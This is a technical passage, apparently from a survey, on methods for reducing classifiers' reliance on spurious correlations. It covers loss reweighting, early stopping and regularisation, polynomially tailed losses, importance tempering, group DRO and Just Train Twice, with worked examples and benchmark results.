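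The evidence on Waterbirds is weaker. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports how training accuracy changed when up to three units were set to zero. The largest change was 12.0 percentage points for a minority group and 2.2 for a majority group. But 12 points is only 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. The network had classified just 48% of that group correctly before any units were zeroed, so it had not reached interpolation and had not fit most of these images.

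### Stopping early and penalising large parameters

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the weights lose their effect. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied what weights do in this early phase by training a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With standard training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

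In a simplified network where the time needed to learn a distinction can be calculated exactly, weights change how quickly the network learns rare classes but not the final model. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, standard training takes about √R times as long to distinguish the rare classes from each other as to distinguish the common ones (about three times as long for R = 10). Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class size make these times equal. The analysis doesn't include a spurious attribute, so it explains why weights help a network learn rare classes sooner but not how much the network relies on a shortcut.

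Early stopping requires leaving some of the training data unfitted, which can lower the model's average accuracy. Choosing when to stop usually takes held-out data with group labels, and Byrd and Lipton asked whether there was any principled way to choose the stopping time. Zhai and colleagues also cite two large benchmark studies in which reweighting methods mostly failed to beat standard training even with early stopping.

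Another remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. This stops θ from growing without limit, so the offset of ln w remains large enough to matter. In the two-point example, a penalty that held the slope at 5 would keep the boundary at −0.41 however long training continued.

Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of the weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, did too, but they could not establish how. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, presumably because it does not limit the size of the parameters.

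A penalty has little effect unless it is strong enough to stop the network from fitting the training data almost perfectly. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a very wide penalised network with a squared loss still gets its training error below a small number ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised standard training by at most about √ε. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger penalties lowered the worst-group error of large models but raised their average error.

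The penalty also makes the weights harder to interpret, because the effect of a weight of 62 now depends on the penalty's strength too. *Contextures* (2025) still describes strong penalties or early stopping as usually required for both fixed weights and distributionally robust methods. The gains from regularised group DRO also depend on such regularisation.

### Losses that preserve the weights

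Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the loss function. The logistic loss falls exponentially, which turns a weight into a fixed offset. They replace it with a loss that falls more slowly, as a power of the margin:

ℓ(m) = 1 / [m − (β − 1)]^α  for m ≥ β

The positive number α sets how fast the loss falls, and the formula applies at margins of β or more. Below β, the loss can be any function that decreases smoothly and keeps the whole curve convex, such as a rescaled logistic loss. Wang and colleagues call this a polynomially tailed loss.

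For linear models that can fit all the training data, they prove that the direction of θ approaches

the θ of length 1 that minimises Σ w_i / (y_i θ · x_i)^α, with every margin positive

The weights now appear in the final solution, and examples with larger weights get larger margins. In the two-point example with α = 1, β = 1 and w = 62, the minority example's margin is √62 ≈ 7.9 times the majority example's. The boundary is at −0.77 whether the slope is 5 or 100.

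The usual inverse-frequency weights are too small for this loss. Wang and colleagues analysed two-class data with many more dimensions than examples, where the majority class was τ times as large as the minority. With α = 1, the weight that works is about τ³, or 1,000 for a class imbalance of 10 to 1.

The cube comes from the geometry. With so many dimensions, the training inputs are nearly at right angles, so an example's margin m depends almost entirely on its own contribution to θ. The slope of the loss 1/m is −1/m², so an example with weight w contributes in proportion to w/m². Since m is proportional to this contribution, m³ is proportional to w, and the contribution is proportional to the cube root of w. The two classes contribute equally when w^(1/3) = τ, or w = τ³.

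With such weights, the error on a balanced test set is at most

exp(−c · n‖μ‖⁴ / (τd))

where n is the number of examples, d is the number of dimensions, ‖μ‖ is the distance of each class centre from the origin and c is a constant. The maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 in the same setting if the imbalance is large enough. When the dimensions and the number of examples grow together at suitable rates, the first error goes to zero while the second stays above 1/8.

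Wang and colleagues tested the polynomially tailed loss on networks trained until they fitted every example. They used two datasets, one with ten times as many cats as dogs and the other a 2% sample of CelebA with only 33 blond men. When both losses were weighted, the polynomially tailed loss improved test accuracy by up to 9 points over the logistic-type loss. Larger weights improved its accuracy further but made little difference to the logistic-type loss.

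The cubed weights were too large to use in practice. Training was stable only up to a power of 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA. Users also have to tune both α and the power. Subsampling with an ordinary loss was a strong competitor. Early stopping helped the new loss as well, so the stopping time still matters.

*Importance tempering* keeps the exponential loss but puts the group's factor inside the exponent. Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, minimise

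(1/n) · Σ e^(−f_g · m_i)

where f_g is a number chosen for each group g. A network of the kind covered by the maximum-margin theory then approaches a solution that makes θ as short as it can locally, while giving each example a margin of at least 1/f_g. Setting f_g to 1/2 for a minority group doubles the margin its examples need. In the example with two points, this moves the final boundary to −0.33.

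The position of the factor matters because adding a constant to a margin has the same effect as weighting the example, while multiplying the margin changes the final classifier. Bayat and colleagues' remedy uses additive adjustments, which are larger for examples that a model misclassifies when it has not trained on them. By the ln w argument, the effect of these adjustments should also fade eventually. Bayat and colleagues stop training early and report a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on CelebA.

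Tempering also makes memorisation add more to ‖θ‖². Memorising an example with twice the margin takes about twice the contribution to θ, which adds about four times as much to ‖θ‖². In the Waterbirds illustration, relying on the bird gives a smaller ‖θ‖² than relying on the background once minority images need about 1.9 times the usual margin, even though it still requires memorising more images.

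| Dataset | Standard training | Fixed weights | Importance tempering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 41.1 | 82.1 | 89.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 47.8 | 83.8 | 90.1 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 63.7 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 64.8 | 75.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, classes 100:1 | 21.5 | 33.2 | 57.2 |

*Worst-group test accuracy in percent, as reported by Lu and colleagues.*

Several figures for standard training and fixed weights are identical to those Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. They were probably not new runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. Lu and colleagues note that fixed weights needed early stopping in their CelebA experiments, which could explain why fixed weights reached 82.1% on CelebA without a strong penalty, a result that may look inconsistent with the theory.

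In a separate test on CelebA with a smaller network of varying width, fixed weights worked best at a width of 20, with a worst-group accuracy of 85.0%, and tempering worked best at a width of 100, with 86.7%. A larger network therefore does not necessarily do worse on minority groups.

The main difficulty with tempering is finding the right factors. For rare classes, the factors should in theory be proportional to the square root of class size, and this choice worked well in experiments. For spurious correlations, the best factor also depends on how clear the core and spurious features are, which cannot be determined from group sizes. Lu and colleagues recommend tuning it by hand.

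## Group DRO: weights that follow the worst group

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) sets each group's weight during training based on its loss instead of its size. The weight rises while the group's loss is higher than the others' and falls once the model has learned the group.

Weihua Hu and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 to handle changes in how common each label is, and Yonatan Oren and colleagues used it in 2019 for language models. Later that year, Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large classifiers and spurious correlations.

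### The objective

Let L_g(θ) be the average loss over the training examples in group g. Standard training minimises the sum of these losses weighted by group size. Group DRO looks for the θ that minimises

max_g L_g(θ)

The word "robust" refers to a second way of writing this. Suppose nobody knows how common each group will be where the model is used. Let q_g be group g's unknown share, so the shares are at least zero and add up to one. The average loss there is Σ q_g · L_g(θ). A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the worst group makes up the whole population. Therefore

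max_q Σ q_g · L_g(θ) = max_g L_g(θ)

A model with a worst-group loss of 0.5 has an average loss of at most 0.5 on every possible mixture of the groups. This bound holds for a population consisting only of waterbirds on land, but not for birds in deserts, which belong to none of the groups. Other versions of DRO bound the loss on every population within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues chose groups instead because the broader versions can improve a model on implausible populations while making it worse on likely ones.

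### The algorithm

The second form suggests training by adjusting θ to lower the weighted loss while adjusting q to raise it. Each step of the algorithm has four parts.

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of the example's loss: q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q · ℓ(θ; x, y)).
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
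4. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ(θ; x, y).

The step sizes η_q and η_θ control how fast the weights and the model change, respectively. The effect on the weights is easiest to see if all groups are updated at once from their full average losses. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups each start with a weight of 0.25, and η_q is 1.

| Group | Loss | exp(loss) | New weight |
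|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.09 |
| Landbirds on water | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.59 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.11 |

A second update with the same losses would raise the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.84. In practice the steps are smaller. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) tried values of η_q from 0.001 to 1. At 0.01, the first update would raise the weight of waterbirds on land only from 0.25 to 0.253, so the model would have time to reduce the loss before the weight grew large.

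A group's weight is proportional to exp(η_q × the sum of its losses so far). The ratio between two groups' weights therefore stays constant only while their losses are equal. Training can settle with several groups at the same loss but very different weights. Any group whose loss stays lower ends up with almost no weight.

The earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues put the weight on the groups with the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable, so they changed the weights gradually. But *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) computed the worst loss slightly differently and did not run into this instability.

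For convex losses, which have no separate valleys in which training can get stuck, there is a convergence guarantee. Let ε be the difference between the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters and the lowest worst-group loss possible. With m groups and T steps, its expected value is at most

2m · √(10 · (B_Θ² · B_∇² + B_ℓ² · ln m) / T)

where B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the length of θ, the slope of the loss and the loss itself. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. Going from 4 groups to 64 makes it at least 16 times as large, so keeping the same bound takes at least 256 times as many steps. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so for them the evidence that the algorithm works is experimental.

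### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

Like fixed weights, group DRO loses its effect once a network fits every training example, because every group's loss is then close to zero.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning pretrained networks on three datasets. They first used ordinary settings and trained long enough to fit the data: 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. They then repeated the image experiments with an L2 penalty 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. In a third set of runs, they stopped early, after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI.

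| Dataset | Regularisation | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

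*Worst-group test accuracy in percent.*

On CelebA with ordinary settings, the two methods had the same worst-group test accuracy, and both fitted at least 99.9% of every group in training. With the strong penalty, neither could fit every training example. Training accuracy on the worst group was 40.4% for standard training and 93.4% for group DRO. The penalty also kept training and test accuracy close together, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new photographs.

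Waterbirds is a partial exception, because group DRO was already 17 points ahead with ordinary settings even though both networks classified every training image correctly. The effect of the weights had probably not fully faded after 300 epochs.

The early-stopping rows exaggerate the benefit, because one epoch is too short for standard training to learn much about the minority groups. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the penalty and stopping time separately for each method, standard training did much better on the images but still trailed group DRO by 11 to 41 points across the three datasets. In a wider search, Idrissi and colleagues found that group DRO's lead on the images was much smaller.

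An L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI at any of the seven strengths tried. Another option is to add random noise to the gradients, which makes individual examples harder to memorise. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) found that this generally worked as well as an L2 penalty or slightly better, with both group DRO and fixed weights.

Longer training can be harmful without enough regularisation. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) trained a network with group DRO on Waterbirds and found that its worst-group validation accuracy became unstable after about 100 epochs, while training accuracy stayed near 100%. They reduced the problem by applying group DRO only to the last layer, which has far fewer parameters for memorising the training data.

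Well-regularised group DRO is still competitive. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a newer method, lists group DRO at 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, and marks the CelebA figure as the best in its comparison.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, a model can overfit small groups more than large ones. In the penalised Waterbirds model, test accuracy was 15.4 points lower than training accuracy on the smallest group and 1.0 point lower on the largest. The training loss therefore underestimates how badly the model does on small groups.

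Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups:

max_g [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ]

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen on held-out data. The square root comes from statistical learning theory, where bounds on the difference between training and test loss typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

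With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The waterbirds' training loss must therefore be about 0.23 lower than the landbirds' for the two adjusted losses to be equal. The term does not depend on θ, so it has no direct effect on the gradient. It works by giving small groups more weight. In standard training it would have no effect, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

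The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where groups differed less in how much they overfitted, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. When the constant was too large, at C = 4, the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones. Piratla and colleagues set C to zero on most of their other datasets because tuning it made little difference.

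### When fixed weights can give the same model

Group DRO would be unnecessary if someone could work out the right weights in advance. For convex losses, such weights always exist. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and two groups with losses

L_1 = 4θ²  and  L_2 = (θ − 1)²

The larger of the two losses is smallest at θ = 1/3, where both are 0.44. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the weighted loss is also smallest there. With equal weights, as in inverse-frequency weighting, the minimum is at θ = 0.2, where the second group's loss is 0.64. The correct weights depend on the shapes of the two losses, and finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

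If the loss is not convex, there may be no correct weights. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points. The worse of the two losses is lowest at the parameter setting θ*, where it is 0.6. Two other settings, θ_1 and θ_2, each give a very low loss on one data point but a loss of 1.0 on the other.

Suppose the well-served point has a loss of 0.1. With equal weights, the average loss is then 0.55 at θ_1 or θ_2, which is lower than the 0.6 at θ*. Increasing one point's weight lowers the weighted average further at the setting that suits that point. So every choice of weights leads to θ_1 or θ_2 rather than θ*. This shows that the two objectives differ, but does not guarantee that the group DRO algorithm would find θ* in a real network.

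Group DRO's advantage over fixed weights depends on the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues searched over the same penalties and stopping times for both methods. Group DRO did better on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%), CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%) and especially MultiNLI (77.7% against 64.8%). Only group DRO could also use the size adjustment, which probably explains part of its lead on the two image datasets.

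Zhou and colleagues compared group DRO with equal sampling of the groups, using a different language model and nine groups for MultiNLI. Group DRO again did much better on MultiNLI (77.9% against 67.0%) but slightly worse on CelebA (86.1% against 86.8%). Since the shortcut in MultiNLI is weak, group DRO's lead there mainly suggests that adaptive weights help when the smallest groups are not the hardest.

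### Noisy and intrinsically hard groups

A group's loss can also be high because its labels are wrong or its inputs contain too little information. Group DRO raises that group's weight in either case, even if no model could do better.

Piratla and colleagues tested Group DRO with a linear classifier and three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. They flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. Group DRO then trained almost entirely on that group and neglected the two clean groups, including the small one.

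The reason is that the noisy group's loss has a floor. If a fifth of the labels are random errors, the lowest average logistic loss a model can reach without memorising is

−0.2 · ln 0.2 − 0.8 · ln 0.8 = 0.50

If the loss on a clean group is 0.3 and η_q is 0.1, each full update multiplies the noisy group's relative weight by exp(0.1 × 0.2) = 1.02. After 500 updates, that weight has grown by a factor of about 22,000. A large network could get below the floor by memorising the wrong labels, but the strong regularisation that group DRO needs prevents this.

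One remedy is to compare each group's loss with the best loss achievable on that group. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) calls the difference regret; other papers call it excess loss. In the paper's example, the task is to choose one number to predict data from two sources. The first source always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prediction must be either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

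| Prediction | Loss on constant source | Loss on random source | Worst loss | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst loss gives 0.6, which improves the random source by only 0.03 and makes the constant source worse by 0.21. Minimising the worst excess loss gives 0.3. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) found the same pattern in simulations. As the noise became more unequal, the group DRO solution moved towards the noisiest groups, while the excess-loss solution did not move.

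But excess loss can also select the worse model. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and a second has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second seems clearly preferable, and group DRO selects it. The excess-loss criterion selects the first, because a third model can reach zero loss on the first group, so the tiny difference there decides the choice.

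Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* that excess loss is also harder to minimise, because the best achievable loss is unknown and has to be estimated for every group. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) estimated this loss in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* by training separate models on each group, testing them on held-out patients, and then subtracting a margin for uncertainty.

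This worked when they split health-survey participants into groups, some with more informative measurements than others. Their method, which also shares information between groups, had a worst excess loss of 0.28, compared with 0.30 to 0.37 for four alternatives. But the estimates are least reliable for small groups, which most need the correction. For a hospital with only 123 patients, the margin cut the estimate of unavoidable loss from 0.237 to 0.027, so the method treated nearly all of that hospital's loss as avoidable.

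For datasets like Waterbirds, excess loss equals ordinary loss because each group contains only one label. A model that always predicts that label has zero loss on the group, so the best achievable loss is zero. Using excess loss only makes a difference for groups with mixed labels, such as the patients of one hospital.

Two other remedies do not require this estimate. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) replaces the highest group loss with the average of the k highest, so no group's weight can exceed 1/k. Piratla and colleagues instead give weight to the groups whose gradients most reduce the loss averaged over all groups. A group with random label errors gets less weight under this rule because fitting those errors does not help other groups. On clean benchmarks, their method beat group DRO by about four points on Waterbirds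 and CelebA and matched it on MultiNLI.

Piratla and colleagues also found group DRO worse than standard training on three WILDS datasets, where the groups are hospitals, countries or world regions. On satellite images of land use, for example, accuracy in the worst region was 30.8% with group DRO and 32.3% with standard training. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs, so they are stronger evidence that group DRO didn't help than that it did harm.

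### Groups that do not match the shortcut

Group DRO gives every example in a group the same weight. If some examples in a group support the shortcut and others contradict it, raising the group's weight increases the influence of both kinds.

Zhou and colleagues constructed such a case by dividing the CelebA training set into two mixed groups. One group contained all 1,387 blond men, 1,387 other men and 48,749 non-blond women. Whatever weight this group gets, non-blond women outweigh blond men by at least 35 to 1. Worst-group test accuracy fell from 86.1% with the correct groups to 42.9% with the mixed groups, close to the 40.1% of standard training.

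That division was deliberately difficult, but grouping data only by the spurious attribute causes the same problem. Zhou and colleagues tested this on tweets labelled as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. The spurious attribute was the writer's dialect of English. Group DRO reached 56.0% with 16 groups, one for each combination of dialect and label, but only 35.2% with four groups, one for each dialect. Standard training reached 34.3%.

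Also giving more weight to high-loss examples within each group raised worst-group accuracy to 82.9% for the mixed CelebA groups and 48.4% for the four dialect groups.

Less severe errors in the group definitions do less damage. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which created 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty.

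Overlapping groups are another difficulty. The usual formulation, given for example in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026), assumes that every example belongs to exactly one group, but in the 16-group version of CivilComments an example can belong to several. Giving every combination of identities and label its own group removes the overlap, but with eight identities and two labels this produces 512 groups, many of them tiny or empty.

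*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) notes that, in the extreme case where the spurious attribute is as detailed as an entire image background, every group contains a single example. Minimising the worst group's loss then means fitting every training example, which encourages memorisation.

### A group label for every example

Group DRO needs to know the group of every training example to compute each group's loss. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is often unrealistic, because people may not want to disclose attributes such as their race, and labelling medical subgroups, such as types of lung tumour, takes a lot of expert work.

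Lokhande and colleagues' method needs group labels for only some of the data. It assigns the unlabelled examples to groups so as to maximize the weighted loss, while keeping each group's share close to its share of the labelled data. If the true assignment satisfies this condition, the resulting loss is at least as high as the true group DRO loss, so reducing it also limits the true loss. The method does not try to guess anyone's actual group, which the researchers consider important for privacy.

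Software can also propose group labels, but it is least reliable when the rare groups are very small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used a program that clusters images by the parts that influenced a model's answer. Most of the study's training sets had only eight images in each minority group. The program performed poorly with this imbalance and with complex attributes.

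Other methods need group labels only for a small held-out set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes one that weights each example separately and matches or exceeds several methods that use group labels for all the training data.

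## Finding the rare examples from a first model's errors

Early in training, a network that relies on a shortcut gets many minority examples wrong, so its mistakes can stand in for missing group labels. Several methods use one model's mistakes to choose which examples to weight more heavily when training a second model. The best known is Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021.

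### Just Train Twice

JTT has four steps.

1. Train a first model in the standard way for T epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set, E.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set in the standard way.

The second model therefore minimises

λ · Σ_(i in E) ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i) + Σ_(i not in E) ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

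With λ = 1, this is standard training. The best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 on MultiNLI and CivilComments. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on held-out data with group labels. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that when the settings were chosen without such labels, JTT was no better than standard training except on a simple digit task.

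Like other methods with fixed weights, JTT needs strong regularisation. Its best L2 penalty on Waterbirds was 10,000 times as strong as the best one for standard training.

### Why the first model must stop early

If the first model were trained until it classified every training example correctly, the error set would be empty. This happens easily. Delzer and Bender found that their models often classified every minority example in the training set correctly and still did badly on minority groups in the test set.

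On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got good results when they trained the first model for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse results when they trained it for much less or much longer. A model trained too briefly makes mistakes of every kind, and one trained too long has memorised the minority images.

Between these extremes, there is a period when the first model's errors help identify the rare examples. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tracked the loss on majority and minority examples in image datasets with an easy shortcut. The loss on majority examples fell quickly to almost zero, while the loss on minority examples rose at first and started to fall only once the majority loss was low.

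Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove that such a period exists in a simplified model. Let α be the majority's share of the data, and let β_s and β_c measure the strength of the spurious and core features. If

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

then for some time after training begins, the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example. Equivalently, the logistic loss at the expected margin is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for majority examples and above it for minority examples, since ln 2 is the loss at a margin of zero. An error set collected at that point would contain the minority examples and nothing else.

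The spurious feature only has to be 1.11 times as strong as the core feature when the majority share is 95%, as in Waterbirds, but five times as strong when the share is 60%. The theorem applies to very wide networks and averages over their random starting values, so real error sets are much less clean.

The theorem also doesn't give a practical stopping time. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the timing matters when group DRO uses groups inferred from training errors. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79% with the best stopping time and 68% without early stopping, compared with 61% for standard training and 87% for group DRO with human group labels.

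### Results on the four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with two other methods that use no group labels for the training data. One of these, CVaR DRO (CVaR is "conditional value at risk"), trains a single model, using only the fraction α of examples with the highest loss at each step. The average loss on this fraction is an upper limit on the loss of any group that makes up at least α of the data. The best α they found for Waterbirds was 0.2, but waterbirds on land make up only 0.012 of the training set, so the limit does not apply to them.

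*Learning from Failure* trains two networks side by side. The first is meant to rely on the shortcut, and its loss function is

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by p^q. With q = 0.5, the multiplier is three times as large for an example with p = 0.9 as for one with p = 0.1, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network then weights each example by

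L_1 / (L_1 + L_2)

where L_1 and L_2 are the two networks' ordinary losses on it. If the first network has a loss of 2.0 on an example and the second has a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.8.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 | 67.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 | 71.1 |
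| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 77.4 |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 82.0 |

*Worst-group test accuracy in percent, as reported by Liu and colleagues.*

JTT closes 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO, averaged over the datasets. The share ranges from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. JTT also lowers average accuracy, which on CelebA fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

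On CivilComments, JTT mostly upweighted toxic comments, the rarer class, which explains its result more simply than finding minority examples does. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, and non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common, apparently because the first model had labelled almost everything non-toxic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the classes does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

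On MultiNLI, the first model's errors did little to isolate the worst group. That group was only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and the error set contained about 30% of all sentence pairs.

### What the error set contains

On Waterbirds, the error set included 49 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land, the worst-performing group under standard training, for a recall of 87.5%. Its precision was 19.1%, so it contained about 49 / 0.191 ≈ 257 images, of which about four out of five belonged to other groups.

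Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was, which gives approximate counts for the rest of the error set. The last column of the table is calculated with the best factor, λ = 100.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of weight before | Share of weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
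| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model got these images wrong because waterbirds are rare. The same effect appears in CelebA, where about three quarters of the error set are blond women.

This impurity is useful. After reweighting, waterbirds have 56% of the weight among images with a land background and 67% among those with a water background, so the background gives almost no information about the label. A classifier that used only the background could do no better than answering "waterbird" every time.

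If the error set left out the waterbirds on water, the reweighting would overcorrect. Landbirds would have 87% of the weight on water backgrounds and waterbirds would have 56% on land backgrounds, so a model could still use the background as a shortcut, now associating water with landbirds and land with waterbirds. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

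Another experiment used the true group labels to upweight only the images counted as minority examples. The resulting model reached just 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. On CelebA, this upweighted the largest group, women who are not blond, because they were counted as minority examples.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether it matters which individual images JTT flags. They replaced each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. So JTT works without upweighting the exact images the first model got wrong, as long as each group gets roughly the right total weight, and 257 imperfectly chosen images are enough for that.

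Replacing the flagged majority images with random majority images of either class did more harm, lowering worst-group accuracy considerably. Landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on water by more than three to one, so a random draw would replace most of the flagged waterbirds with landbirds and undo the balance between the classes.

The error set can also contain mislabelled examples, which JTT then upweights along with the rest.

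### Why recomputing the error set hurts

Liu and colleagues tested on Waterbirds whether it helps to update the error set as the second model improves. They replaced the error set at regular intervals with the second model's current errors and retuned the other settings for each interval.

| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
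| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

The likely reason is that the second model makes different errors from the first. The first model relies on the background, so it misclassifies images with a misleading background. The second model is trained with extra weight on those images and soon classifies many of them correctly. They then drop out of the error set and lose their extra weight, and other images replace them. If the error set is updated often, the model can start misclassifying the minority images again before it has learned to rely on the bird.

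CVaR DRO has this problem at every step. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the examples it selected, compared with a steady 19% for JTT. At some points it selected only about a fifth of that group. On CelebA, blond men made up a slightly larger share of its selection than of JTT's, but it selected only 13% of them, while JTT selected 95%. Group DRO also uses the current losses, but avoids this problem because an image stays in its group after the model has learned it.

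Frequent updates to the error set are harmful, but occasional ones seem not to be. Updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%, slightly more than the 86.7% of ordinary JTT. Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the set fixed is critical, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

### Inferring groups instead of a list of errors

The first model can also be used to divide the data into groups for a method such as group DRO. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) look for the split into two "environments" that makes a fixed first model behave most differently between them.

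"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" multiplies the model's output by a number w and measures how fast the loss in each environment changes with w. It searches for the split of the training examples into environments that makes this change largest. Suppose the model relies on the background to classify birds. A larger w makes the model more confident, which lowers the loss on images where the background matches the bird and raises it on images where it does not. These effects cancel when an environment mixes the two kinds of image, so the search tends to separate them.

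On Waterbirds, the search placed most minority images in the same environment. Group DRO with the inferred environments reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for standard training and 84.6% with the true groups. On CivilComments the gain was smaller, from 61.6% to 67.0%. There, Creager and colleagues used a faster version of the search, which separated the first model's errors from its correct answers, as JTT does.

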